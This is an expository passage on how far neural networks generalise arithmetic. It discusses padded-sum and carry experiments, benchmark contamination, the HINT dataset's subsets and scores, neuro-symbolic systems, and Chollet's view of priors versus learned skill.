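To avoid this problem, Shintani trained small transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums and tested them on three-digit ones. The training data now contained every local case, so a missing case could not be the cause of any failure. All the numbers had a fixed width, with zeros in front where necessary, and each test added one difficulty to the one before:

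| Test | Example | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 49+07=056 | None |
| The same sums with padding | 049+007=0056 | Layout |
| Three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | A real hundreds digit |
| Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 | Adding the carry to the hundreds |
| Sums above 999 | 782+289=1071 | A carry into the thousands |

Padding alone cut the standard network's accuracy from 92% to 0.08%, and its accuracy was 0.02% on three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. Shintani then looked for the cause, fixed the problem with suitable training examples, and examined the remaining errors.

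The standard network has separate parameters for each position in the string. The 9 is the second character in 49+07 but the third in 049+007, so what the network learned about the second position no longer applies. The padded strings are also three characters longer, so the parameters for the last positions had probably never been trained. Some collapse was to be expected from this design. Networks with a more direct encoding of place value predicted more individual characters correctly, but still got almost no complete answers right. Only adding the padded sums to the training data helped much, raising accuracy on them to 44%, but this meant they were no longer out-of-distribution.

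The repaired networks still got almost no real three-digit sums right. Two-digit sums never exceed 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer in the training data was 1 when the tens column produced a carry and 0 otherwise. A network could therefore treat the hundreds digit as a carry signal, which gives 0 instead of 5 for 241+320. The networks' internal scores favoured the carry signal over the correct digit. Extra examples aimed at this confusion reversed the preference, whereas the same number of repeated ordinary examples did not. On sums such as 241+320, the share of answers with the first two digits right rose from 0.02% to 69%.

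**Combining the parts.** Only 3% of complete answers to those sums were still right, because the last two digits were usually wrong. A network might write the 04 of 0462 correctly but get the 62 wrong. Shintani took a network that had already received the carry repair and compared further training sets of equal size. Examples that taught the first two digits made little difference, and examples that taught the last two helped somewhat. Teaching the last two digits together with the correct first two worked best, with 54% to 70% of answers right on the three kinds of three-digit sum. With the same training, a network with two layers instead of one and twice the width reached 72% to 75%.

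In at least 95% of cases where the larger network got the first two digits right but the whole answer wrong, only the tens digit was wrong. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Examples designed to correct both errors raised accuracy on sums above 999 from 66% to 82%, and did so in nine of ten repeated runs.

The comparisons with equal amounts of other data are the strongest part of this work, since they show that the content of the extra examples mattered and not just their number. But every repair changed the training data, often by adding what the original training lacked, so the final 82% does not measure how well a network generalises from two digits to three.

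The networks were also tiny. The smallest used only 16 numbers to represent each character, and after training on both layouts its accuracy on ordinary two-digit sums fell from 92% to 59%. A network that can't retain its own training examples may go through stages that a larger one would skip. Shintani repeated the comparison of training sets in the larger network and found the same ranking, but did not vary network size systematically or try other ways of writing the sums. The method of adding one difficulty at a time carries over to other systems more than the four stages do.

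### When the training data are unknown

Shintani knew every sum in the training data. Developers of language models often don't publish their training data, and outsiders then cannot tell whether a test problem is in-distribution. A 12-digit sum might be unlike anything in the data, or the data might include thousands of similar worked examples from the web.

Many researchers assume that their test data are new. Hupkes and colleagues call this an assumed shift, and found that its share had grown over the five years they examined. They attribute this mainly to large training collections that are often private, and saw "a movement of the field in the wrong direction". They also record the stage of training at which a shift occurs. For example, when Hu and colleagues removed a block of sums from GPT-2's additional training, they had no control over the sums in its pretraining text, so they could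 guarantee a shift only between the additional training and the test.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that pretraining gives a model broader coverage and reusable knowledge, but can also make the model look robust merely because a benchmark resembles the pretraining data. Term frequency probably matters too. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), 2022 research found that models did better on numerical problems whose terms were more common in their pretraining text.

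Researchers can sometimes detect that a model has memorised a test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the whole question. Meta's Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate was zero. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) used two other methods to check whether models had been exposed to its test sets, but most of the results were inconclusive.

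New arithmetic problems are easy to generate, so a model can be tested on problems whose answers it hasn't memorised. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, with 1,000 random expressions for each length from 1 to 20 steps, all created after Qwen2.5's release. They used it to investigate why further training with random rewards, rather than rewards for correct answers, had improved Qwen's score on MATH-500. On the new expressions, only rewards for correct answers gave a steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

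But new problems can still be of a familiar kind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that pose essentially the same task as a test problem in different words. The search found at least one for every problem in a well-known set of programming exercises. No standard method for removing test problems from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

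They then trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems and tested them on the other half. On a set of reasoning puzzles, scores on the other half rose by about 20 percentage points. The rise was 10 to 11 points when duplicates were only as common as in real training data. Performance on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, although some of those comparisons were weak. These were not arithmetic tests, but the same could easily happen with sums. Generating expressions at random guarantees that the model hasn't memorised the answers, but it may still have trained on the same type of expression.

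Researchers who need a stronger guarantee have to know or control the pretraining data. If the data is open, they can search it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) used such a search to estimate a lower bound on how often sums of two numbers below 100 occur in a large public collection. A search for sums in an expected format can miss the same sums written in words or in a table.

Researchers can also change a model's pretraining data. *Nothing from Something* (2026), which investigates whether a language model can discover zero, removed text containing numbers from the pretraining data before teaching the model single-digit arithmetic. Filtering made arithmetic much harder for the model to predict, which confirmed that the model had seen little of it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of a model's pretraining data with generated mathematics problems whose solutions had at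 most ten steps. The model could solve some problems that needed more steps, but its accuracy fell quickly as the problems became more complex. This design does not control the rest of the pretraining text.

Training a small model from scratch is still the cleanest option. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this because out-of-distribution data is hard to define for large models. However, the results may not hold for the large models people use.

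Someone who can only test a finished model can still vary one property of the problems in small steps. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, warn that many tests described as out-of-distribution may be too close to the training data to be demanding. They expect a system that follows a rule to get worse only gradually, because of slips and limited memory. For example, if a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its slips are independent, it will get about 74% of ten-step problems right and 54% of twenty-step ones. A sudden drop at one length is harder to explain by slips, and may mark the limit of what the training data covered.

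## Three levels of a concept in the HINT dataset

Shintani could tell where a network went wrong because each test added one difficulty to plain sums. HINT (Handwritten arithmetic with INTegers) does something similar with whole handwritten expressions, such as 2+3×9. A learner has to recognise the symbols, work out how they combine, and calculate the result, and the dataset is meant to test each of these abilities. *A HINT from Arithmetic*, a 2021 preprint, describes the dataset. A revised version was published under a new title at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

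### From random expression to handwritten problem

A program generates a random expression from the digits 0 to 9, the four basic operators and parentheses. Every number in the expression has a single digit, but intermediate results can be larger. The program calculates the answer, then replaces each symbol with a randomly chosen handwritten picture of it. During training, the learner gets the row of pictures and the final answer. It isn't told which picture is a 3, which operation comes first, or what any intermediate step gives. The learner writes its answer with the units digit first, the order that made addition easier to learn in experiments by Lee and colleagues.

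Li and colleagues call this weak supervision. It is hard to learn from because a wrong answer doesn't reveal which step failed. Suppose a network evaluates 2+3×4 as 20 instead of 14. It may have added before multiplying, since (2+3)×4 is 20. Or it may have used the right order of operations but misread the 3 as a 2 and the 4 as a 9, since 2+2×9 is also 20. In either case, the training algorithm receives only the correct answer, 14.

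Two of the operators also differ from the ones taught in school. Subtraction never goes below 0, and division rounds up to the next whole number:

| Expression | Ordinary arithmetic | HINT |
|---|---|---|
| 3−5 | −2 | 0 |
| 3−5+4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7÷2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 7÷2×2 | 7 | 8 |

With these changes, every value in every calculation is a non-negative whole number. A network that starts from random parameters has not yet learned what a minus sign usually does, so it can learn HINT's version as easily as the usual one. The same is not true of a model that has already learned ordinary arithmetic.

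### Three levels and five subsets

The three levels of a concept in HINT are perception, syntax and semantics. Perception means recognising the symbols in the pictures. Syntax means working out how the symbols combine, for example that 3 and 9 belong together in 2+3×9. Semantics means knowing what the symbols stand for and computing with them, for example that 3×9 is 27.

Each level comes with its own kind of new material. A poster by Li and colleagues lists them as going from seen to unseen images for perception, from short to long expressions for syntax, and from small to large values for semantics. The last two need a precise definition. Let $|x|$ be the number of operators in an expression $x$, and let $v_{\max}(x)$ be the largest value that occurs anywhere in working it out, including the final answer. Every training expression satisfies

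$$|x| \le 10 \quad \text{and} \quad v_{\max}(x) \le 100$$

The test set goes up to 20 operators and values of 10,000. It has five subsets, and in the two-letter names the first letter stands for short or long expressions and the second for small or large values:

| Subset | Operators | Largest value | Expression in training? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | Yes, with other pictures | Any training expression |
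| SS | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | No | 9×9+9 |
| LS | 11 to 20 | Up to 100 | No | Thirteen 1s added together |
| SL | Up to 10 | 101 to 10,000 | No | 9×9+9×9 |
| LL | 11 to 20 | 101 to 10,000 | No | Twelve 9s added together |

The expression 9×9+9 has two operators and equals 90, so it belongs in SS if it did not occur in training. Adding thirteen 1s takes twelve operators but gives only 13, so it is an LS problem. The expression 9×9+9×9 has only three operators, but it equals 162. Adding twelve 9s takes eleven operators and gives 108, so it exceeds both limits.

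The limit on values applies to intermediate results as well as the answer, so a problem in SL or LL can have a small answer. For example, 9×9+9×9−9×9−9×9 equals 0 but is an SL problem because the calculation reaches 162.

All the test pictures are new, so every subset tests perception when the input is handwriting. In subset I, only the pictures are new. SS resembles a random hold-out, with new expressions from within the training range, while the other three subsets require extrapolation in length, value or both. Subset I should therefore be the easiest and LL the hardest.

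The researchers also ran the tests with typed symbols instead of pictures, which removes perception from the task. In that version nothing in I is new, so a score on I only measures how well the network has learned its training expressions.

### What the trained networks scored

The baseline networks came from two families. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward as they read. The others were transformers. An experiment log by the researchers, *HINT experimental report*, gives these results in per cent for handwritten input:

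| Network | Parameters (millions) | I | SS | LS | SL | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 24.2 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 30.8 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 31.7 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 11.3 | 20.9 |
| Standard transformer | 34.5 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Transformer with relative positions | 36.3 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| The same with shared layers | 19.3 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 62.4 | 10.9 | 19.6 |

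Attention lets the LSTM look back at particular symbols as it generates the answer. Relative positions encode how far apart two symbols are, while a standard transformer encodes only each symbol's place in the whole sequence. A universal transformer uses the same parameters in every layer, so it has fewer of them. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) had already shown that such basic changes improve transformers on five tests of systematic generalisation, including the DeepMind Mathematics dataset. On another of these tests, accuracy rose from 35% to 81%.

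The standard transformer failed to learn the task at all. It scored 20.9% on the same expressions it was trained on, with only the pictures changed. Misread digits don't explain this score, since it identified 99.1% of single handwritten digits correctly. Its 5.7% on long expressions is therefore no evidence about whether transformers can generalise to greater length. Testing that requires comparing networks that have learned the training range.

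The best transformer averaged 53.3% over the whole test set in the log and 53.1% in the published table. With typed symbols it did better on every subset:

| Subset | Typed symbols | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| I | 98.0% | 88.3% |
| SS | 96.8% | 85.9% |
| LS | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| SL | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| LL | 22.4% | 19.6% |

Misread digits could account for more than half of the gap between the typed and handwritten columns. The network read single digits with 98.9% accuracy. If reading errors are independent and each one makes the answer wrong, an expression with six digits should keep about 94% of its accuracy ($0.989^6$) and one with sixteen digits about 84% ($0.989^{16}$). In the table, the handwritten score is 89% of the typed score on SS and 80% on LS. Misread operators and parentheses may explain the rest of the gap. A strength of HINT's design is that one can subtract most of the effect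 of reading errors, whereas in *Machine Number Sense* a misread 7 looked the same as a wrong subtraction.

New expressions inside the training range cost the network almost nothing, as the step from 98.0% on I to 96.8% on SS shows. Length cost it more, though part of the loss must come from slips adding up over more steps. Suppose that a typical SS expression has six operators and a typical LS expression fifteen. If the network made slips at the same rate per operator, its LS score would be about

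$$0.968^{15/6} \approx 0.92$$

Accuracy was 78.2%, so longer expressions led to more errors than accumulated slips alone would explain. Still, most answers were right on expressions up to twice as long as any in training.

The four networks that learned the task reasonably well scored between 31% and 62% on LS, but only between 9% and 11% on SL, where the values are large. A better design evidently made almost no difference to the SL score, and the networks all scored higher on LL than on SL, although LL is supposed to be harder.

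### Why LL came out easier than SL

LL problems exceed both limits of the training range, while SL problems exceed only one. If the difficulties of the levels simply added up, no network should do better on LL than on SL.

The size of the final answers probably explains this. *A HINT from Arithmetic* reports that accuracy is close to zero when the answer is above 100, and that 29% of all test answers are. That is about 13,500 of the 46,620 test problems. They must all be in SL, which has 8,640 problems, or LL, which has 10,000, because the answer itself counts as one of the values. The other 5,100 or so problems in these two subsets have answers of 100 or less.

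The best transformer, given typed symbols, solved about 1,010 SL problems and 2,240 LL problems, or 3,250 in total. If nearly all of these had answers of 100 or below, the network solved a little over 60% of the 5,100 such problems. Its scores on SL and LL would then mostly reflect how many of these small-answer problems each subset contains. If it did equally well on them in both subsets, they would make up about 18% of SL and 35% of LL.

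That difference is plausible because only a subtraction, a division or a multiplication by 0 can bring a calculation back down once it has gone above 100, and a longer expression has more chances to include one of these. The figures of 18% and 35% are inferences from the totals, but they are enough to explain the odd order of the two scores.

It also means that a network may get some answers right without calculating with large numbers. For example, it can get the answer to (9×9+9×9)×0 from the ×0 at the end, without working out the 162. This shortcut works on every expression of that form, and the resulting answers count as correct in a subset meant to test calculation with large values. The answer 0 is common in HINT anyway, since the altered subtraction gives 0 whenever the second number is at least as large as the first, which is true for 55 of the 100 pairs of digits.

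A stricter version of SL would count only problems whose final answer is above 100. Judging by the figures above, the trained networks would score close to zero on it.

### What else changes when values get larger

A score near zero on large answers looks like a clear failure of semantics. But SL changes more than the size of the values.

The answers get longer in testing. In training, no answer exceeds 100, so the network writes at most two digits except when the answer is exactly 100. To answer 162, it has to write a third digit in a position where the training answers only had a 1. Shintani's networks had much the same trouble with the hundreds digit. Exact match also gives no credit to a network that gets the 2 and the 6 of 162 right but stops before writing the 1.

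Some of the local digit cases are also missing. If no total exceeds 100, a column can receive a carry and pass one on only when the answer is exactly 100. That rules out every case with an incoming carry in which the two digits add up to 10 or more, which is 45 of the 200. Consider two SL problems of the same form:

- In 9×9+9×9, the last step is 81+81. The columns need 1+1 and 8+8 without any carry coming in, and both cases occur in training in the units column.
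- In 7×8+7×8, the last step is 56+56. The tens column needs 5+5 with an incoming carry, which never occurs in training.

Even a flawless column procedure is not enough to solve the second problem, as in Shintani's carry-chain split. HINT's networks may not add in columns at all. The example shows only that SL combines, in one score, problems that require facts missing from the training data and problems that don't.

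Short expressions also need multiplication to reach large values. An expression with ten operators has eleven digits, and eleven 9s add up to only 99. Subtraction and HINT's division never make a value larger, so every SL expression must contain at least one multiplication. An LL expression can pass 100 by addition alone, since twelve 9s add up to 108. The appendix to *A HINT from Arithmetic* confirms that multiplication is more common in SL. If a network is worse at multiplying than at adding, that will also lower its SL score.

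LS has a milder version of the same problem. Values have to stay at or below 100 through up to 20 operations, which favours expressions with less multiplication or more steps that shrink the value. The LS expressions therefore differ from the training expressions in their mix of operators as well as their length.

A machine that has the concept of addition should be able to add 56 and 56, so the networks' failure still counts against them. But the SL score doesn't show why they fail. It would help to test problems whose large values return to a single digit without an obvious shortcut, to test problems with three-digit answers that need no missing local case, and to score answers digit by digit. The results could show whether the networks have trouble calculating with large values or writing them down.

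### GPT-3 and the altered operators

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-3, the OpenAI language model, without training it on HINT. They used a version from 2022 called text-davinci-002, gave it the expressions as text, and tried 100 problems from each subset. Prompting it to write a chain of thought improved its accuracy considerably. With a chain of thought, it scored as follows, next to the best trained transformer:

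| Subset | Trained transformer, typed symbols | GPT-3 with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| I | 98.0% | 42% |
| SS | 96.8% | 36% |
| LS | 78.2% | 5% |
| SL | 11.7% | 49% |
| LL | 22.4% | 6% |

SL was the transformer's worst subset and GPT-3's best, so the order of LS and SL is reversed. With 100 problems per subset, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so SL may not have been easier for GPT-3 than I or SS. But the difference between 49% and 5% is far too large to be due to chance.

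One reason for the reversal is that the subsets are defined by HINT's training data, which GPT-3 never saw. A value of 162 is outside the range for a network trained on values up to 100, but GPT-3's pretraining text must have contained many numbers above 100, so SL did not test whether it could extrapolate to larger values. I and SS were also alike for GPT-3 in one important respect, since it had practised on neither. GPT-3 could also write out its working, whereas the trained networks had to produce the answer directly.

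But part of GPT-3's low scores comes from the way the researchers asked and marked the questions. Each question was just "What is" followed by the expression, and didn't mention that subtraction stops at 0 or that division rounds up. If GPT-3 was asked for 3−5+4 and gave the ordinary answer, 2, it would be marked wrong because HINT's answer is 4.

This must have affected many problems. Of the 100 possible subtractions of one digit from another, 45 go below 0. Of the 90 possible divisions of a digit by a nonzero digit, 58 leave a remainder. If all four operators are equally common, ordinary arithmetic and HINT disagree on about 27% of expressions with a single operator. Longer expressions have more places where a difference can arise, though a later step sometimes removes it, for example by multiplying by 0. An LS problem has at least 11 operators and must stay below 101, so it will usually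 contain several subtractions or divisions. SL problems are shorter and rely more on multiplication, for which HINT and ordinary arithmetic agree.

The altered operators thus lower GPT-3's scores most on the subsets where it did worst. It is unclear how much of the gap they explain. Long expressions are also harder because each extra step is another chance for error, so GPT-3 could well have scored badly on LS even with fair marking. One could find out by running an ordinary calculator on the same 500 problems. If it scored 20% on LS, GPT-3's 5% should be compared with 20% rather than 100%.

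A tester could easily repair the comparison by stating the two altered definitions in the question, which turns the test into one of following unfamiliar rules, or by marking the answers according to ordinary arithmetic. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to how current language models would do on HINT. Unstated definitions would affect a newer model just as much, because even a model that never made a mistake in ordinary arithmetic would lose points on every problem where HINT's definitions give a different answer.

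### Six new concepts from a few examples

People can often learn an unfamiliar symbol from a few examples. Li and colleagues tested separately whether networks can do the same, by adding six new concepts to the original ones. They further trained networks that had already learned the main dataset on a small number of expressions containing the new concepts, then tested whether the networks could use those concepts in more complicated expressions.

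Suppose that an invented symbol, ◇, stands for the larger of two numbers, and that a learner sees only expressions and final answers. The example 3◇5=5 fits "take the larger number", but also "take the second number". Adding 7◇2=7 rules out the second possibility. Neither example shows whether ◇ comes before or after addition. An example like 2+3◇5 would, because the answer is 7 if ◇ comes first and 5 if addition does. If the expressions are handwritten, the learner must also recognise the symbol in different people's writing, and it must learn all three levels of the concept from a few answers.

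In the few-shot test, the networks fell well short of human performance. According to the *HINT experimental report*, the universal transformer with relative positions did much better than the LSTM with attention, and most of its advantage came from the subsets that require generalisation in syntax and semantics. In the larger main experiment, however, these two networks had scored almost the same on SL and LL, with the LSTM slightly ahead.

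An adult who first sees ◇ already knows what "the larger of two numbers" means and only has to connect the symbol to that idea, whereas the networks were trained only on HINT. A gap between people and networks therefore shows that the networks learn new concepts poorly from few examples, but part of it reflects what the human participants already knew. A pretrained language model would be closer to the participants in prior knowledge.

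### The projection of 10³³ parameters

Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more training data could solve HINT by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. On LL, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that 90% accuracy would require $10^{33}$ parameters and $10^{15}$ training examples, which they labelled "Impossible!"

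The best transformer had 19.3 million parameters, so the projection extends the trend by almost 26 powers of ten. If accuracy starts at around 20%, that works out at

$$\frac{90 - 20}{26} \approx 2.7$$

points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The data requirement is also far out of proportion. The log's training runs had 100,000 steps with 128 expressions each, or 12.8 million expressions in total counting repeats, and $10^{15}$ is about 80 million times as many.

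These numbers are good evidence that the networks were gaining very little from size, but much weaker evidence of how larger networks would perform. Accuracy can't follow a straight line forever, because it stops at 100%, and it may stay flat for a long time before rising quickly. The networks also got almost no large answers right, so whatever gain the researchers measured on LL came mainly from problems with answers of 100 or less. A line through those gains is therefore a poor guide to the size at which a network would begin to get three-digit answers right. A network might never do so with this training data, or it might do so after a small change in method.

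Later work on multiplication gives an example of such a change. *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*, from the University of Chicago, reports that networks with two to twelve layers got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. Adding layers didn't help, but changing the training signal raised accuracy to 99%. This supports Li and colleagues' main point that scaling up the same method is a poor way to teach a network arithmetic. It also shows why a projection based on one training method can't establish what resources the problem itself requires.

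On HINT, too, changing the design improved results more than increasing the size. The best transformer had the fewest parameters of all the networks in the log. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a separate module for each of the three levels, and this system beat the previous best accuracy by 23%.

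## Learning a concept or having it built in

Li, Zhu and colleagues knew what arithmetic looks like when they chose the three parts of their Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine. Anyone interpreting the machine's scores on HINT therefore has to ask how much of the concept it learned from examples and how much it had before training began. This question is much less pressing for an ordinary network. A pocket calculator, for example, has a general capacity to add that it did not learn.

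### Small programs for each symbol

The first part is a neural network that recognises the symbols in the pictures. The second is a parser, also a neural network, that arranges the symbols in a tree. For 2+3×9, the tree joins 3 and 9 first, then adds 2. The third part attaches a small program to each symbol and runs the programs from the bottom of the tree up. A search procedure assembles these programs from a few primitives, including zero, increment (add 1), decrement (subtract 1), a test of whether a condition holds, and recursion, which lets a program call itself.

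That is enough for all of HINT's arithmetic. The digit 3 is zero incremented three times, and a program for addition needs only one line:

$$a+b=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } b=0\\ (a+1)+(b-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So 3+2 becomes 4+1, then 5+0, which is 5. A similar program for subtraction takes 1 from both numbers until the second is 0. If decrement leaves 0 unchanged, this gives 0 for 3−5, as HINT requires. A division program can count the subtractions needed to reduce the first number to 0. For 7÷2 that is four (7, 5, 3, 1, 0), which is also HINT's answer. These primitives most easily produce the same altered operators that put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

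HINT supplies only final answers, so the machine has to guess the steps in between. When its answer is wrong, it searches for a change to those steps that would have given the right one, and each part of the machine then trains on the repaired steps. For example, if it has grouped 2+3×4 as (2+3)×4, regrouping gives the right answer and the parser receives a corrected example. But a repair can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. If the machine reads 2+6 as 2+5, changing the 5 to a 6 fixes the error, but changing the 2 to a 3 also gives 8 and would train the machine to misread the 2.

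### Where the machine gained

These are its scores on HINT's five subsets, in per cent, next to those of the best transformer:

| Subset | Transformer, symbols | Machine, symbols | Transformer, images | Machine, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| SS | 96.8 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| LS | 78.2 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| SL | 11.7 | 95.9 | 10.9 | 83.2 |
| LL | 22.4 | 77.6 | 19.6 | 58.2 |

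Nearly all the improvement is in SL and LL, the subsets with values above 100. On images, the machine beat the previous best overall score by 23 percentage points, and about 22 of those came from these two subsets.

This is also where the design helps most. A transformer trained on HINT has to learn to write numbers above 100 from data that lack some of the local digit cases. The machine doesn't need those cases because it doesn't add in columns. Its built-in increment works on any whole number, including the step from 199 to 200. The 95.9% on SL therefore shows that the machine found programs that work beyond the training range, but not that it learned which numbers come after 100.

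The remaining errors are mostly on longer expressions. With typed symbols, accuracy drops from 97.3% on SS to 83.7% on LS, and from 95.9% on SL to 77.6% on LL. A correct program for addition works equally well in a long expression, so the errors probably come from the parser, which is trained on short expressions. If so, the part that uses built-in primitives extrapolates almost perfectly, while the parser, a trained network, still limits the system's overall accuracy.

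### The same machinery as a lookup table

Li, Zhu and colleagues prove that a machine made of such parts can fit its training data without generalising. For any finite dataset, some setting of the machine reproduces every answer in it by acting as a lookup table. The recogniser can give each training input its own number, and a program can then run through a chain of tests that returns 14 if the number is 1, 90 if it is 2, and so on.

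The machine generalises because it favours short programs that it can reuse in many expressions. This is an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design or training that makes it favour one rule over others that fit the same data.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out a standard result that explains why short rules are a good bet. Suppose a rule takes $k$ bits to describe and fits all $n$ randomly drawn training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples drawn in the same way satisfies

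$$\text{error} \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.7% when $\delta$ is 0.01. A table that uses 5 bits for each stored answer has $k=5n$, so the bound is more than 3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

But the length of a rule depends on the language that describes it. Addition takes one line in a language with increment and recursion, but could take far more without them. By choosing the primitives, the designers decided which rules would count as short. Their choices also worked beyond arithmetic, since the same design scored 100% on SCAN and PCFG, two benchmarks for interpreting commands and manipulating strings.

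### Systems that start with the whole rule

Other systems have addition built in. In MNIST addition, named after a collection of handwritten digits, the learner sees pictures of digits and has to give their sum. The task comes with predefined addition rules, as *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) notes, so the learner only has to learn to read the digits. *Casper* (2026) therefore uses $0.995^n$, the probability that a recogniser with 99.5% accuracy reads all $n$ digits correctly, as the reference score for a sum of $n$ digits. This score is 92% for 16 digits and 0.6% for 1,024.

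A system with the right rule can also get sums right while misreading the digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and gives a toy example with two training sums, 4+5=9 and 3+2=5. A network could read the 4 as 6, the 5 as 3, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. It would then answer 10 for 4+2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries, which are ways to exchange digits that keep every training sum correct.

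The full MNIST addition task, which contains every pair of digits, is provably free of these shortcuts, according to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026). Because the task includes doubles such as 3+3=6, a network that reads every 3 the same way gets that sum right only if it reads them as 3s.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It allows a direct comparison of learned and built-in addition because it has separate leaderboards for trained networks and networks whose parameters people set by hand. The boards have listed a trained network with 62 parameters and a hand-coded one with 10, both at 100% accuracy. In October 2026, Ganesan reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent had built a 5-parameter network that got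 all 10,010 test sums right. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show whether a network learned addition or had it built in.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how one of the hand-coded networks works. The network weights each digit by its power of ten and keeps the amount still to be written as a single number. At each step it writes the largest digit that fits into that amount, rather than adding column by column. Its designer doubts that training could feasibly find this solution, partly because the very large internal scores would probably make training unstable.

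The same network has 95, 36 or about 12 parameters, depending on what one counts and how far one departs from the standard design. Much of the network's knowledge about addition can be in its architecture, so a tiny parameter count doesn't mean that it contains little such knowledge.

### Chollet's argument about priors and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task or supply enormous amounts of training data. His example of the second is a table that answers each new input by finding the nearest stored one. Given examples dense enough to cover the task, the table can reach any level of skill without generalising any better.

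He proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, accounting for how much the new problems differ from the old ones. If two learners with similar priors both reach 99% on three-digit sums, one after 1,000 examples and the other after a million, the first has learned more efficiently.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation means handling situations that are new to the system, and developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that are new to both the system and its developers. HINT's large values were new to the Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine but not to its developers, some of whom had helped make the dataset, so SL was not a new kind of problem by the stricter standard. A program that provably sorts every list doesn't generalise in Chollet's sense, because its success is certain.

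Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task is all one cares about. For sorting lists, for example, a proven program is exactly what one would want. His argument is about what a score shows about the ability to learn. His definition of intelligence may still be too narrow. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that intelligence as a whole comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. For arithmetic datasets, it is enough that the same score is stronger evidence of learning when the learner started with less built in and saw fewer examples.

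### Every learner starts with something

One reply is that every learner starts with something built in. Any finite set of sums fits addition, but it also fits infinitely many other rules that give different answers to other sums. A learner with no preference among these rules couldn't answer a new sum. A related result, the No Free Lunch theorem, shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

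People start with preferences too. Chollet draws on Core Knowledge, the theory in developmental psychology that humans are born with abstract representations of small numbers and can compare, add and subtract them. On this view, a child who learns column addition could already do a little arithmetic as an infant. If so, giving a machine increment and decrement is less of a cheat than it first appears, though increment works on every whole number and the infant's abilities cover only small ones.

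Chollet uses these findings to support his proposal, which allows systems to start with some knowledge built in. He wants test designers to list the knowledge each test assumes and to compare only systems that start with similar knowledge.

Even the format of the training data can supply part of the answer. When Lee and colleagues wrote answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000 examples. With the units first, their network learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly, since each new digit then required only the local digit rule. One can roughly order the systems by how much people supplied:

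| System | What people supplied | What was left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded adder | Everything | Nothing |
| MNIST addition system | The addition rule | Reading digits |
| Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine | Primitives and separate parts | Reading symbols, grouping them, and a program for each |
| Small transformer with reversed answers | Units-first order | Matching up digits and the local digit rule |

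### Pretraining, written steps and tools

Pretrained language models have few built-in rules for arithmetic, but they are trained on vast amounts of text. There are only a million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, so a large collection of text could cover them densely, and a high score on such sums may come from the sheer amount of training data. No collection of text could cover 20-digit sums densely, but even success on random sums of that length doesn't show how efficiently the model learned its procedure.

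Pretraining can also replace learning from the benchmark. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) evaluates prompting a pretrained model, rather than training a network, on tasks that include adding five handwritten digits. A good score from such a system would not show what a model can learn from the benchmark's training examples.

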